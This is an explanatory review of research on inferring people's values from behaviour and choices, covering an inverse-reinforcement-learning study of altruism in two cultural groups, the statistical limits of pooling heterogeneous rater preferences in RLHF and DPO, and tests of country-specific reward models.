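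But once the two values are in the table, the order of the agents is almost guaranteed. Let $A$ be the total reward an agent expects from its own money, including penalties, and let $B$ be the expected number of steps in which the other agent has money, with later steps discounted. If policy 1 is best for a value of 0.08 and policy 2 is best for 0.27, then

$$A_1 + 0.08B_1 \geq A_2 + 0.08B_2$$

$$A_2 + 0.27B_2 \geq A_1 + 0.27B_1$$

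Adding the two inequalities gives $0.19\,(B_2 - B_1) \geq 0$, so the second policy keeps the other agent supplied with money for at least as long as the first does, and donating is the only way to do this. Any two values in the same order would have given the same result, even if they had been chosen at random. The experiment confirms that the training worked, but it is little evidence that the kitchen reward captured a general concern for others.

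The difficult part of transfer is recognising that an onion in someone else's hands and money in someone else's account represent the same thing, and the researchers did this themselves. They acknowledge this and list learning such general features from data as future work. Matching the features differently could have changed the result. If they had chosen "onion on bridge" to represent the other agent's welfare, the agents would have used different values. If they had counted how much money each agent had, instead of whether it had any, giving would have reduced a rich agent's own reward by more.

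Oliveira and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has checked the agents' donations against human ones. They suggest having Latino and White participants play the donation game, and write that a mismatch would mean the AI was "culturally misaligned". To explain why a mismatch might occur, they cite Cronk's finding that Maasai men played the trust game differently when he framed it as a local custom. Even if the same group donated more among both people and agents, this would be weak confirmation, since it has a 50% chance of occurring by luck. A better test would compare how often people and agents donate, and check whether people also give more when they are rich and the other player is broke.

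### Other differences between the groups

Women made up 77.9% of the White participants but 51.8% of the Latino participants, and men shared more than women in round 1. In their supplement, Oliveira and colleagues report that gender had twice as large an effect as cultural group. They also found that Latino participants still shared significantly more than White participants after controlling for age, gender and political orientation.

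That adjustment supports the difference in behaviour, but the researchers fitted the rewards to the unadjusted traces. If the effect of gender is twice that of group and is the same in both groups, the different mix of men and women accounts for about a third of the gap between 0.24 and 0.14. The agent trained on Latino participants' data may therefore be more generous partly because it learned from more men. Fitting rewards to samples with equal numbers of men and women would remove this problem. The groups also differed in politics, with 41.1% of White participants and 20.9% of Latino participants in the centre.

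Participants received $2 for about ten minutes, however many soups they delivered, so giving away an onion lowered their score but not their pay. Oliveira and colleagues say this may have exaggerated the difference between the groups, which might change if players earned money for each soup. They also did not ask participants what they believed about their partner. If more people in one group suspected that the partner was a program, that suspicion would appear in the fitted rewards as a lack of concern for others.

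### After a minute of help

Round 2 tests whether sharing reflects a stable trait. Participants whose partner had helped them gave away about twice as many onions per soup in round 3 as in round 1, a highly significant increase. Those whose partner had not helped them shared about as much as before. One minute of help thus raised sharing by a larger factor than the roughly 1.7 that separated the two groups (0.24 versus 0.14). The groups differed significantly only in round 1.

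Finding out how hard it was to work in the difficult kitchen can't explain the increase, because everyone played there in round 2. Participants may have wanted to return the favour, concluded that people are supposed to help in this game, or learned what the bridge was for. The fitted rewards can't represent the change, because none of the 18 inputs records whether the partner has helped before. Oliveira and colleagues used only round 1 for training, so the rewards describe how people treat a stranger they have not yet dealt with, and would underestimate how much the same people share a few minutes later.

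People could still have stable values. Someone who always wants to repay kindness, for example, would have a stable weight on reciprocity, even though their sharing would vary with their partner's behaviour. That weight may itself depend on the relationship. *Would you return a favor?* (Trafton, 2026) describes experiments at MIT in which people generally returned generosity only to partners of equal or unknown status. The partner in the cooking game is anonymous, so their status is unknown, but that might not be true of the resource-poor agent in the donation problem.

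Average sharing hardly changed among the participants who received no help, which is some evidence of stability. But the average could also stay the same if some people shared more and others shared less. A correlation between each person's sharing in rounds 1 and 3 would show whether the same people were generous both times, but the paper doesn't report one.

### Would copying have worked as well?

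Oliveira and colleagues concede that a program trained only to copy each group would also have reproduced its average behaviour in the original kitchen. But they argue that a reward assigns values to features that can recur in new situations, and that people can inspect those values to understand what an agent is doing.

The first advantage is real in principle, but the donation problem doesn't demonstrate it. A researcher could have skipped IRL, used the sharing rates of 0.14 and 0.24 as the probabilities of donating, and got the same order of the groups. The reward did produce a more sensible pattern of giving, because it took both agents' balances into account, but only a comparison with human donors could show whether that pattern is more accurate. A reader who inspects the values can check that one group's is higher, but it is harder to tell what a value means when a network with thousands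 of adjustable numbers produced it.

Villin and Dimitrakakis also tried copying the chefs' behaviour in their simulated kitchen. Copying gave an error of 0.548 in the chef's success, somewhat larger than the error with rewards inferred from one pair of chefs and more than twenty times the error with rewards inferred from three pairs. Inferring rewards was therefore much better than copying only when the researchers had seen the chefs with different partners. In round 1 of the human experiment, everyone had the same kind of partner in the same kitchen, so the data cannot show whether people wanted to help that partner or liked using the bridge.

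The paper and its supplement also don't report whether the reward learned from Latino participants predicts the behaviour of other Latino participants better than the reward learned from White participants does, which is the most basic test of group-specific rewards. Oliveira and colleagues trained on traces from all 300 people, leaving nobody for testing. They measured how closely each agent's paths matched the human ones during training, but do not report this measure for the other group or for individuals. They have published their data and code, so other researchers could fit a separate reward to half of each group and test each reward on the remaining halves of both groups.

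Such a test would need a measure that takes probabilities into account, because someone who always guessed that an onion would go into the participant's own pot would be right 84% of the time without knowing anything about either group. With about ten traces per person, researchers could also check whether a participant's first few onions predict the rest better than the group label does.

Meltzoff, one of the researchers, told Joseph that the work was an initial "proof of concept". Rao, the senior author, suggests in the University of Washington press release that the approach would scale with more data and that companies could use it to adapt a model to a culture before deployment. But the study covered two groups and one kind of altruism, in a game where helping was a single clear choice, and Oliveira and colleagues warn in the paper that the results may not extend to complicated real-world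 situations. They add that an agent that learns from a group's behaviour could learn its prejudices, and suggest filtering what the agent observes and does.

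## What pooled, anonymous comparisons can reveal

Oliveira and colleagues knew which group each participant belonged to. Developers who train language models on human preferences often don't know this about their raters. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters pick the better of two answers to a prompt. The developer pools the choices, fits one reward to them with the Bradley-Terry model, and trains the language model to write answers that earn a high reward. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the separate reward and uses the Bradley-Terry model to fit the language model to the choices directly. Both methods treat the pooled choices as if one person had made them all.

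If raters disagree, a reward fitted to their pooled choices can differ from the average of their rewards, so the model may learn to prefer answers that are worse for people on the whole. Those choices may also not be enough to work out which preferences people hold and how common each one is. Collecting more data of the same kind does not solve either problem.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

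Suppose 70% of raters favour answer A by 1 unit of reward and 30% favour answer B by 5 units, all with a choice consistency of 1. A then wins slightly more than half of the comparisons:

$$0.7 \times \frac{1}{1+e^{-1}} + 0.3 \times \frac{1}{1+e^{5}} = 0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.007 \approx 0.514$$

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to this figure gives a reward difference of $\ln(0.514/0.486)$, or about +0.055. But the true average difference is $0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 5 = -0.8$, so the fitted reward ranks the wrong answer higher.

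The error arises because the logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger. A rater who favours A by 1 unit picks A 73.1% of the time, 23.1 points above chance. A rater who favours B by 5 units picks B 99.3% of the time, 49.3 points above chance, so a preference five times as strong has only about twice the effect. The fitted +0.055 equals an average of the two rewards with 84% of the weight on the majority instead of 70%.

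*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical example of the harm that pooling comparisons could do. A chatbot advises American students applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a government grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, even though this information may decide whether poorer users can afford college.

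In a second population, everyone might favour A by 0.055. A would again win 51.4% of comparisons, so no method of fitting could distinguish this population from the first, even though the average reward favours A in the second and B in the first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result for raters who always pick the answer they like better. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) extends it to any model in which the chance of choosing an answer varies continuously with the difference in reward. With at least two answers and two types of rater, anonymous choices cannot determine how the answers rank by average reward.

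These proofs allow each answer to have any reward. If the reward is instead a weighted sum of measurable features, comparisons of very similar answers could in principle reveal the average difference in reward, because the logistic curve is almost straight near zero. Suppose A and B differ in one feature, and a researcher shrinks the difference to a hundredth of its size. The majority now favours A by 0.01 and the minority favours B by 0.05, so A wins 49.8% of comparisons. This implies a difference of −0.008, a hundredth of the true average. But the researcher would need about 250,000 comparisons for the result to lie two standard errors from 50%. The raters would also have to follow the logistic rule for differences they could hardly notice. If they always picked the answer they liked better, A would win 70% of the time however small the difference.

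The average is a debatable target. Shirali and colleagues defend it by showing that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards gives a ranking that can be determined from the types' choices. For example, a developer who wanted to maximise the reward of the worst-off type could not tell from choices which type that is, because adding 100 to every reward of one type changes none of its choices but can change which type is worst off. They still call the choice of rule for combining rewards a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

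### Ranking answers by how often they win

With more than two answers, the pooled reward ranks them by their *Borda count*, which Siththaranjan and colleagues define as the average probability that an answer wins against the others. The name comes from an equivalent old voting rule.

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of answers. The result follows because, if the data contain every pair equally often, the best fit makes each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, apart from a small correction that keeps the rewards finite. An answer with a higher fitted reward has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so it must also have more actual wins. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO has the same property.

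The Borda count can disagree with the average reward even if the majority agrees with the average on every pair. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two types are equally common:

| Answer | Reward for type 1 | Reward for type 2 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

B has the highest average and beats both of the others, winning 50.2% of the time against A and 52.0% against C. But A beats C 57.5% of the time, so A's average win rate is 53.6%, compared with 51.1% for B, and the fitted reward ranks A first.

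The ranking also depends on the mix of answers the developer sampled. If A and B are equally common, B ranks first when C makes up 2% of the sampled answers, but A ranks first when C makes up 4%, even though the raters' preferences are the same in both cases.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) explain this sensitivity in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* The only preference information in pairwise data is how often people prefer one answer to the other in each pair that appears. The Bradley-Terry model can match all of these frequencies only if the odds multiply, so that the odds for A against B equal the odds for A against C times the odds for C against B. In the example, the odds are 1.35 for A against C and 0.92 for C against B, so the model predicts odds of about 1.25 for A against B. A should then win 55% of the time, but it actually wins 49.8%.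 When no exact match exists, the fit minimises the average KL divergence between the real and predicted frequencies. Pairs that appear more often count for more in this average, so the fit shifts if the developer compares C with the others more often.

Siththaranjan and colleagues interpret an answer's Borda count as its average percentile in the raters' own rankings, provided raters always pick the answer they like better. However much one rater loves an answer, their preference can't count for more than a first-place ranking. *The Sign Estimator* also reports that the standard approach can give too much influence to weak or uncertain preferences and too little to strong ones.

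The Borda count ranks answers by average reward if raters' departures from the average are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for every answer, and if that distribution is not too unusual. These conditions could hold if disagreement is mostly random error. They fail when some answers divide people more than others, as information about the Pell Grant does.

Pooled comparisons can also favour a compromise over options with a higher average reward. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of people judging summaries. One type gives a long summary a reward of 4, a medium one 1 and a short one 0. Another gives the same rewards in the opposite order, and the third gives 1 to the medium summary and 0 to the others. The medium summary has the lowest average reward, 1 against 1.33 for each of the others, but it beats each of them 50.3% of the time.

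To see how common such problems are, Shirali and colleagues used surveys by the Pew Research Center. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and people with no party leaning from how often each group gave each answer. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward, but the Borda count ranked the next answer up the scale first, though it was only the second or third choice of each group. Across 1,519 questions, changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of them and the top answer for 136.

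The survey opinions are real, but no respondent compared two answers. The researchers calculated the comparisons from a model of choice. The figures therefore show that real disagreements are large enough for the sampling of answers to matter, but they don't measure how often a deployed chatbot has learned the wrong ranking.

### Different populations with the same pairwise choices

A pooled reward may not show who wants what, even when it is a fair average. Suppose half of the raters in one population rank three answers a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a. In another population, all six rankings are equally common. If every rater always follows their own ranking, each pair of answers splits the raters evenly in both populations, so the pooled comparisons look the same.

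| | Half a, b, c and half c, b, a | All six rankings equally common |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer a to b | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer b to c | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer a to c | 50% | 50% |
| Put b first of the three | 0% | 33% |
| Prefer b to c, among those who prefer a to b | 100% | 33% |

Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations. The Bradley-Terry model fits both perfectly by giving all three answers the same reward, so a perfect fit is no evidence that raters agree. Two versions of a chatbot could satisfy everyone in the first population but would leave a third of the second without their favourite answer. The populations differ in the last two rows of the table, but a researcher can fill in those rows only by offering three answers at once or by recording which choices came from the same person.

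Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove a version of this for raters who follow the logistic rule and whose rewards are weighted sums of features. Suppose half of the raters have one set of weights and the other half have the opposite weights. If the first half choose an answer with probability $p$, the second half choose it with probability $1-p$, so the average is 50% whatever the weights are.

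Suppose the only feature is length, which is −1 for a short answer, 0 for a medium one and 1 for a long one. Half of the raters put a weight of 3 on length and half put −3. Choices between two answers look the same as if nobody cared about length. But if raters pick the best of all three, they choose the medium answer with probability

$$\frac{1}{e^{3} + 1 + e^{-3}} \approx 0.047$$

compared with 0.333 if nobody cares. One choice per person is enough to tell these populations apart, provided there are many people.

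The general theorem comes from Jeremy Fox and other economists, who proved it in 2012. If raters choose the best of at least three options, infinitely many raters with one choice each determine the whole distribution of weights. The conditions are:

- The reward is linear in features that the researcher knows.
- The features vary freely in every direction around zero, so the data include answers that differ slightly in every combination of features.
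- Raters' weights are unrelated to the questions and answers they see.
- Extreme weights are rare enough, as they are in a normal distribution.

When answers have features close to zero, choices between two of them reveal the average weight and the average of its cube, but not the average of its square, because the logistic curve treats opposite weights symmetrically. These choices therefore cannot show how widely people differ. Choices among three such answers also reveal the averages of its square and other even powers. Under the last condition, the averages of all the powers determine the distribution.

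This relies on small differences in frequencies that only a very large sample could measure. It also assumes that raters follow the logistic rule when they choose among three answers, which is a stronger assumption than for two. If a third answer changes how people see the other two, the inferred distribution will be wrong.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea with simulated raters, who each made only one choice among phrases that described personalities. Two of the three simulated personalities had opposite weights. The researchers used an EM version of DPO to infer the types and train a language model for each. For each personality, the table gives the accuracy of the model that suited it best.

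| Training | Personality 1 | Personality 2, opposite of 1 | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| Types inferred from choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Types inferred from choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

The third option helped with the two opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, but accuracy was still far lower than when the types were known. For the third personality, a single model for everyone was better than either method of inferring types. The scores also don't account for the problem of deciding which model a new person should get.

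A second test used real survey answers from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, but again simulated the individual raters. Each rater made choices about 32 questions, which gives the algorithm a longer record to sort them by. Compared with one model for everyone, accuracy rose by 2.9 points for Britain and 1.3 for Pakistan, and fell by 1.7 for Indonesia and 0.7 for Mexico. Because both tests simulated the raters, neither shows that three-way choices by real people reveal real types.

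### What disagreement means

When half of the raters choose answer A and half choose answer B, they may be two camps with firm opinions. They may also all be undecided and answer more or less at random. Or most may consider the answers equally good, or impossible to compare, and pick one only because the form requires it. A developer might offer different versions of a chatbot in the first case, treat the disagreement as noise in the second, and ask a clearer question in the third.

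Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out how much anonymous choices can say about this. They describe each question with three numbers:

- $\mu$, the overall direction: the share of choices for A minus the share for B
- $\tau$, lasting disagreement: the variance between raters in each rater's own average direction
- $\alpha$, the share of responses that would be neither A nor B if the form allowed it

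Anonymous forced choices determine $\mu$ but leave the other two almost free. Any combination is possible that satisfies

$$\alpha \leq 1 - |\mu| \quad \text{and} \quad \tau \leq 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$$

If A wins 51.4% of the time, $\mu$ is about 0.03. Lasting disagreement could then range from zero to almost its maximum of 1, and up to 97% of raters might have preferred not to choose.

Asking some raters the same question twice determines $\tau$. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

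$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $D_{\text{different}}$ is how often two different raters disagree, and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one rater gives two different answers. In the population with the mild majority and the strong minority, two different raters disagree 50% of the time, but a single rater changes their answer only 28% of the time, so $\tau$ is 0.44. If everyone favoured A by 0.055, both figures would be 50% and $\tau$ would be zero.

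Letting raters abstain determines $\alpha$ directly but does not reveal $\tau$. Repeating questions does not reveal $\alpha$, so a researcher who wants both numbers needs both changes.

The method assumes that a rater's two answers are independent once their preferences are fixed. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which would make $\tau$ too high. The method also assumes that raters without a preference are equally likely to choose either answer. If they tend to pick the answer on the left or the longer one, even $\mu$ will be wrong. Saravanan and colleagues checked the method only on simulated data that matched their assumptions. With 512 ordinary choices per question and up to 64 responses of each new kind, a program could reliably choose among the three reactions to disagreement. With ordinary choices alone, its performance was close to chance.

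Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a different method, *distributional preference learning*, on real comparisons. It gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of a single number, for instance an average and a variance. If raters split evenly between two answers when one seems much better, the method can fit this split by widening the range. The statistic $r^2$ is the share of the total variance in reward that comes from differences between answers. The rest comes from *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects the raters' choices but is missing from the data.

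One study used a public Anthropic dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The researchers knew which instruction each rater had received but hid it from the model. When the model estimated an average and a variance for each answer, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness choices, 0.77 for the harmlessness choices and 0.53 for both together, so the method detected that something was missing from the pooled data.

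Knowing which answers were uncertain was also useful. The standard pooled reward scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. A version of the new method that scored each answer by the low end of its range did so for 13.4%. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

This is good evidence that the method can detect a large conflict between two instructions, but weaker evidence that it can detect conflicts between people. Hidden context includes a single rater's inconsistency as well as lasting disagreement between raters. $r^2$ also depends on the assumed shape of the range. For the helpfulness choices, it was 0.89 with the first version of the method and 0.63 with a version that spread probability over a fixed set of rewards.

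### Linking a rater's choices

Asking each rater the same question twice shows that people disagree, but it does not determine the average reward. Suppose half of the raters favour A by 1.70 and half favour B by 1.50. A wins 51.4% of comparisons, and a rater who answers twice changes their answer 28% of the time, the same as with the mild majority and the strong minority. But the average reward now favours A by 0.10 instead of B by 0.8. If raters compare only A and B, a researcher would need more than two responses per rater to tell the populations apart.

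Pairs of choices by the same person can still improve the fit. Shirali and colleagues use them to estimate $V$, the variance between raters in how much they favour one answer over the other, and add a correction to the usual formula:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) \approx \sigma(\bar{d}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma''(\bar{d})\,V$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average difference in reward, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\sigma''$ is its second derivative, which measures how sharply $\sigma$ bends. The method requires a record that two choices came from the same person, but no names or demographic data. The record is necessary because, as Shirali and colleagues prove, standard estimation methods cannot recover the variance from anonymous choices.

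The correction is only an approximation, and it is poor when people differ greatly. In the first example, $\bar{d}$ is −0.8 and $V$ is 7.56. The formula predicts that A wins 31.0% of the time without the correction and 61.7% with it. The true figure is 51.4%. In a small simulation with three types of rater, the correction moved DPO towards the answers with the highest average reward, and a stronger correction than the theory recommends worked better.

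If every type responds to every comparison, a developer can recover the average difference in reward exactly by keeping only the comparisons on which all the types agree. This works because how often they agree on each answer depends on how strongly each type prefers it. Suppose one rater favours A by 1 and another favours B by 5. The odds that both choose A rather than both choosing B are $e^{1} \times e^{-5} = e^{-4}$. The logarithm of these odds, −4, is the sum of the two raters' differences in reward, so the average is −2.

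Using only the comparisons on which all raters agree wastes a great deal of data. If seven of ten raters favour A by a reward difference of 1 and the other three favour B by 5, all ten would agree about once in 10,000 comparisons. Some methods, such as DPO, fit the language model directly to the choices. Shirali and colleagues prove that if there are more than three types of rater and raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, any such method that reliably finds the best model must ignore every comparison with disagreement. They suggest fitting a separate reward for each type, averaging the rewards, and using the average to relabel the data before running DPO.

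They tested the agreement method on the same Anthropic dataset, replacing the human choices with those of three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium texts. The fitted reward matched the true average in 93.9% of test cases, up from 89.6% with ordinary pooling. For DPO, the match rate rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. They redrew the simulated choices until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with people.

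### Measuring how long people take

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, recover the average preference without knowing which choices came from the same person. They record how long each choice takes, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference.

Their method relies on the *drift-diffusion model* from psychology. A person starts undecided and collects noisy evidence about two answers. The evidence drifts towards the better one at a speed $v$, the difference in reward, and the person chooses when the total reaches $b$ in favour of A or $-b$ in favour of B. A more cautious person has a larger $b$. The probability of choosing A is

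$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2bv}}$$

so if researchers ignore the times, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. With $b = 0.5$, the 70% who favour A by 1 unit take 0.23 units of time on average, and the 30% who favour B by 5 take 0.10. Choices of B therefore take only 0.15 on average, compared with 0.23 for choices of A. If everyone favoured A by 0.055, choices of both answers would take equally long. The times separate two populations that look identical in the choices alone.

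Echenique and colleagues turn this into an estimate by giving every choice a score that depends on its time, positive for A and negative for B:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, w_b(t_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if person $i$ chose A and −1 if they chose B, $t_i$ is the time they took, and $w_b$ is the scoring function. For a person with a given $v$, the time and the choice are independent, and $z$ averages $\tanh(bv)$. For the score times $z$ to average $v$, the score must therefore average $v/\tanh(bv)$, and the researchers prove that exactly one smooth function does this for every $v$. For the mild majority, the score averages 2.16 and $z$ averages 0.46, which multiply to 1. For the minority, the averages are 5.07 and −0.99, which multiply to −5. Averaging these products over everyone gives the true value, −0.8, even if each person makes only one choice.

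The researchers can also estimate $b$ from the fastest responses in the same data. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, an ordinary regression of the scores on the feature differences then gives the average weights. The method does not recover the mix of types.

The method assumes that everyone has the same $b$, which is a demanding assumption when comparing groups. If one group is more cautious, its members take longer whatever they prefer, and the method will infer weaker preferences. Reading speed causes a similar problem. A person may need a minute to read two long answers and two seconds to decide between them, and the model describes only the two seconds. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems, but the basic method does not include them.

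They tested it on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. They fitted two weights to each person's own choices, one on the extra reward and one on the delay, and used the average across people as the target. They then drew anonymous samples and measured how closely the direction of each method's weights matched the target's. On a scale where 1 means exactly the same direction, the method using response times scored about 0.998 with 5,000 choices, while the ordinary method levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. These scores correspond to errors of about 3.6 and 6.5 degrees.

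The improvement is real but small, partly because the ordinary method was already close. The task also had only two features and required little reading, unlike a comparison of two chatbot answers. Standard datasets for tuning language models do not include response times, so nobody can yet repeat the test on them.

### Deciding how much each rater counts

If a developer knows each rater's weights, how to combine them becomes an explicit choice. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, write the combination as

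$$\bar{\theta}_w = \sum_{n} w_n \theta_n$$

where $\theta_n$ contains the reward weights of person $n$ and $w_n$ is how much that person counts. The $w_n$ are never negative and add up to one. By varying them, the developer can reach any point in the *convex hull* of the individual weights, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For the mild majority and the strong minority, this includes every difference in reward between −5 and +1. Counting everyone equally gives −0.8. Anonymous pooling offers no such choice, because a given fitting method returns at most one point, here +0.055, and the developer never decided to give the majority 84% of the weight.

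To work out how each choice would affect people, Wojtowicz and colleagues then summarise a model's behaviour by its *impact*, which is how much more of each feature its choices deliver than a coin toss would. A person's benefit is their weights multiplied by the impact, so finding the best model for any set of $w_n$ is a standard problem of maximising a linear function.

Suppose the model must choose between A and B, and picks A with probability $p$. Compared with a coin toss, each member of the majority gains $p - 0.5$ and each member of the minority gains $-5(p - 0.5)$. The average gain is highest when the model always picks B, in which case each member of the majority loses 0.5 and each member of the minority gains 2.5. If the developer decides that nobody may lose more than 0.2, the model should pick A 30% of the time, and the average gain falls from 0.4 to 0.16. The developer cannot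 calculate this trade-off from an anonymous dataset.

Counting strength of preference also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If everyone in the majority claimed to favour A by 3 units instead of 1, the average would change from −0.8 to +0.6 and the model would pick A. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that picking one rater at random and following their preferences removes the incentive to lie. In this example, that would mean picking A 70% of the time, which leaves people 0.16 worse off on average than a coin toss. Anonymous pooling has the same problem, because voters can gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out.

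Wojtowicz and colleagues apply their rules to real people's preferences about allocating kidneys, distributing donated food, chatbot answers and trolley problems, in which someone must decide whom to save. The results show what each rule would do if the estimated preferences are right, but they don't test the estimates, because the theory takes each person's weights as given.

Estimating those weights requires each person to make at least as many varied choices as there are features, and Chidambaram and colleagues expect realistic rewards for language models to have a great many features. Adding up people's weights also requires a common scale. Larger weights and greater consistency have the same effect on choices, so a rater who answers twice as consistently as another with the same values will count for twice as much.

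## Whether preference models fitted to one population predict another

Pooling people's choices hides how preferences differ between groups, but some chatbot feedback datasets record where each rater lives. With these datasets, a developer can train a reward model on one country's choices and test how well it predicts another country's. Most relevant studies do something easier, such as adapting a general model to a country or comparing finished models with opinion surveys.

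In a study of seven countries, data from the raters' own country raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points for one model and by 0.3 for another. Translating answers or changing their style can shift accuracy by as much, even when the human judgements stay the same.

### What accuracy can reveal about weights

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Researchers usually measure its accuracy, which is the share of answer pairs where it scores the answer the person chose higher than the other. The model is a neural network with millions or billions of parameters, none of which is a weight on honesty or politeness.

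High accuracy in a second population does not show that the two populations have the same weights. In the earlier example, two groups with different weights split ten coins equally, instead of keeping eight, 23% and 35% of the time respectively. A model trained on either group scores the 8–2 split higher, so it is right 65% of the time in the second group. Judged by accuracy, the model transfers perfectly, although the two groups value another player's coins differently relative to their own. A measure that uses predicted probabilities, such as KL divergence, would detect a difference of about 0.05 bits.

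Low accuracy on a second population doesn't show that its reward weights differ from the first's. Suppose raters in two countries care only about whether an answer is correct. If the correct answers in the first country's data are usually long, the model may learn to reward length, and it will predict the second country's ratings poorly if correct answers there are short.

The language model that a reward model is built on also affects its rankings. *RewardBench 2* (2025) scored answers from eight language models to 977 prompts, and reports that reward models ranked answers from the language model they were built on slightly higher than other reward models did. A comparison between two countries should therefore build both reward models on the same language model.

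### Adding data from seven countries

The PRISM dataset contains feedback from about 1,500 people in 75 countries, who talked to 21 language models about values and controversial topics and scored the answers. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) uses this feedback to adapt two general reward models, a small one from OpenAssistant and the larger Tülu 3. For each of seven countries, it trains the models further on 85% of the country's participants and tests them on the other 15%, so the test measures how well the models predict the preferences of new people. The table gives the percentage of answer pairs predicted correctly.

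| Country | OpenAssistant, general | OpenAssistant, with country data | Tülu 3, general | Tülu 3, with country data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.54 | 60.03 | 63.64 | 63.64 |
| South Africa | 64.06 | 61.80 | 63.35 | 61.45 |
| New Zealand | 56.55 | 62.58 | 61.56 | 65.65 |
| Australia | 59.61 | 59.93 | 66.18 | 65.04 |
| Mexico | 51.64 | 60.93 | 51.64 | 52.19 |
| Israel | 63.03 | 65.96 | 62.68 | 62.54 |
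| Canada | 60.40 | 63.58 | 68.79 | 69.55 |
| Average | 58.55 | 62.12 | 62.55 | 62.86 |

Country data helped the OpenAssistant model in six of seven countries. Tülu 3 improved in three, got worse in three and stayed the same in one. Even with country data, the OpenAssistant model was on average slightly less accurate than Tülu 3 without any. This suggests that the weaker model mostly learned what people in general like, or what PRISM's conversations are like, rather than preferences specific to Chile or New Zealand.

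To check this, a researcher could train a model on the same amount of PRISM data from other countries. The obvious choices are the United States and the United Kingdom, which together supply over 40% of PRISM's participants (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, *PLURAL*, 2026). But Oh and colleagues left both out because they regard them as representing majority opinion, and also left out countries with too few participants. Excluding the two countries suits their aim of serving groups that general models neglect, but it removes the most useful comparison. If American data improved predictions for Chile as much as Chilean data did, the improvement would not come from anything specific to Chile.

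The samples are also small. A country needed only slightly more than 20 participants to qualify, and one with 25 would have about four people in its test set. Most of the published percentages for Mexico are consistent with a test set of 122 pairs. If so, Mexico's gain of 9.3 points, the largest in the table, amounts to about eleven pairs.

Adapting the model to country data also introduced some errors. On pairs that the general OpenAssistant model got wrong, the adapted models were right 27% of the time on average. This alone would have raised accuracy by about 11 points, so the adapted models must have lost nearly 8 points on pairs that the general model got right.

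Oh and colleagues designed a method to limit such losses. It can discard pairs for which the general model already predicts the choice of the country's raters. It also gives less weight to pairs for which the general model strongly predicts the opposite choice, since these may reflect mistakes or extreme views. The best versions averaged 63.4% with OpenAssistant and 63.0% with Tülu 3. However, the method gives the least weight to the choices that differ most from everyone else's, and real cultural differences might be largest there. The data are also in English, so they may not represent what people in Chile or Mexico prefer in Spanish.

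### Comparing rewards with survey answers

Another approach is to test which groups a trained reward model resembles. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from American opinion surveys, answered by 60 demographic groups, and on data from PRISM. For each question, Yang used the logistic rule to convert a model's rewards for the possible answers into percentages, then compared these with the percentage of a group that chose each answer. The comparison gives an alignment score, which is 1 when the two distributions are identical.

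Scores varied more between models than between groups. On PRISM, alignment with all participants combined ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models. But the models ranked the groups in a similar order. On the American surveys, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 would mean the same order every time. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.05 for citizenship. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Yang also tried to steer the models towards particular groups with prompts, but found no evidence that this overcame their biases.

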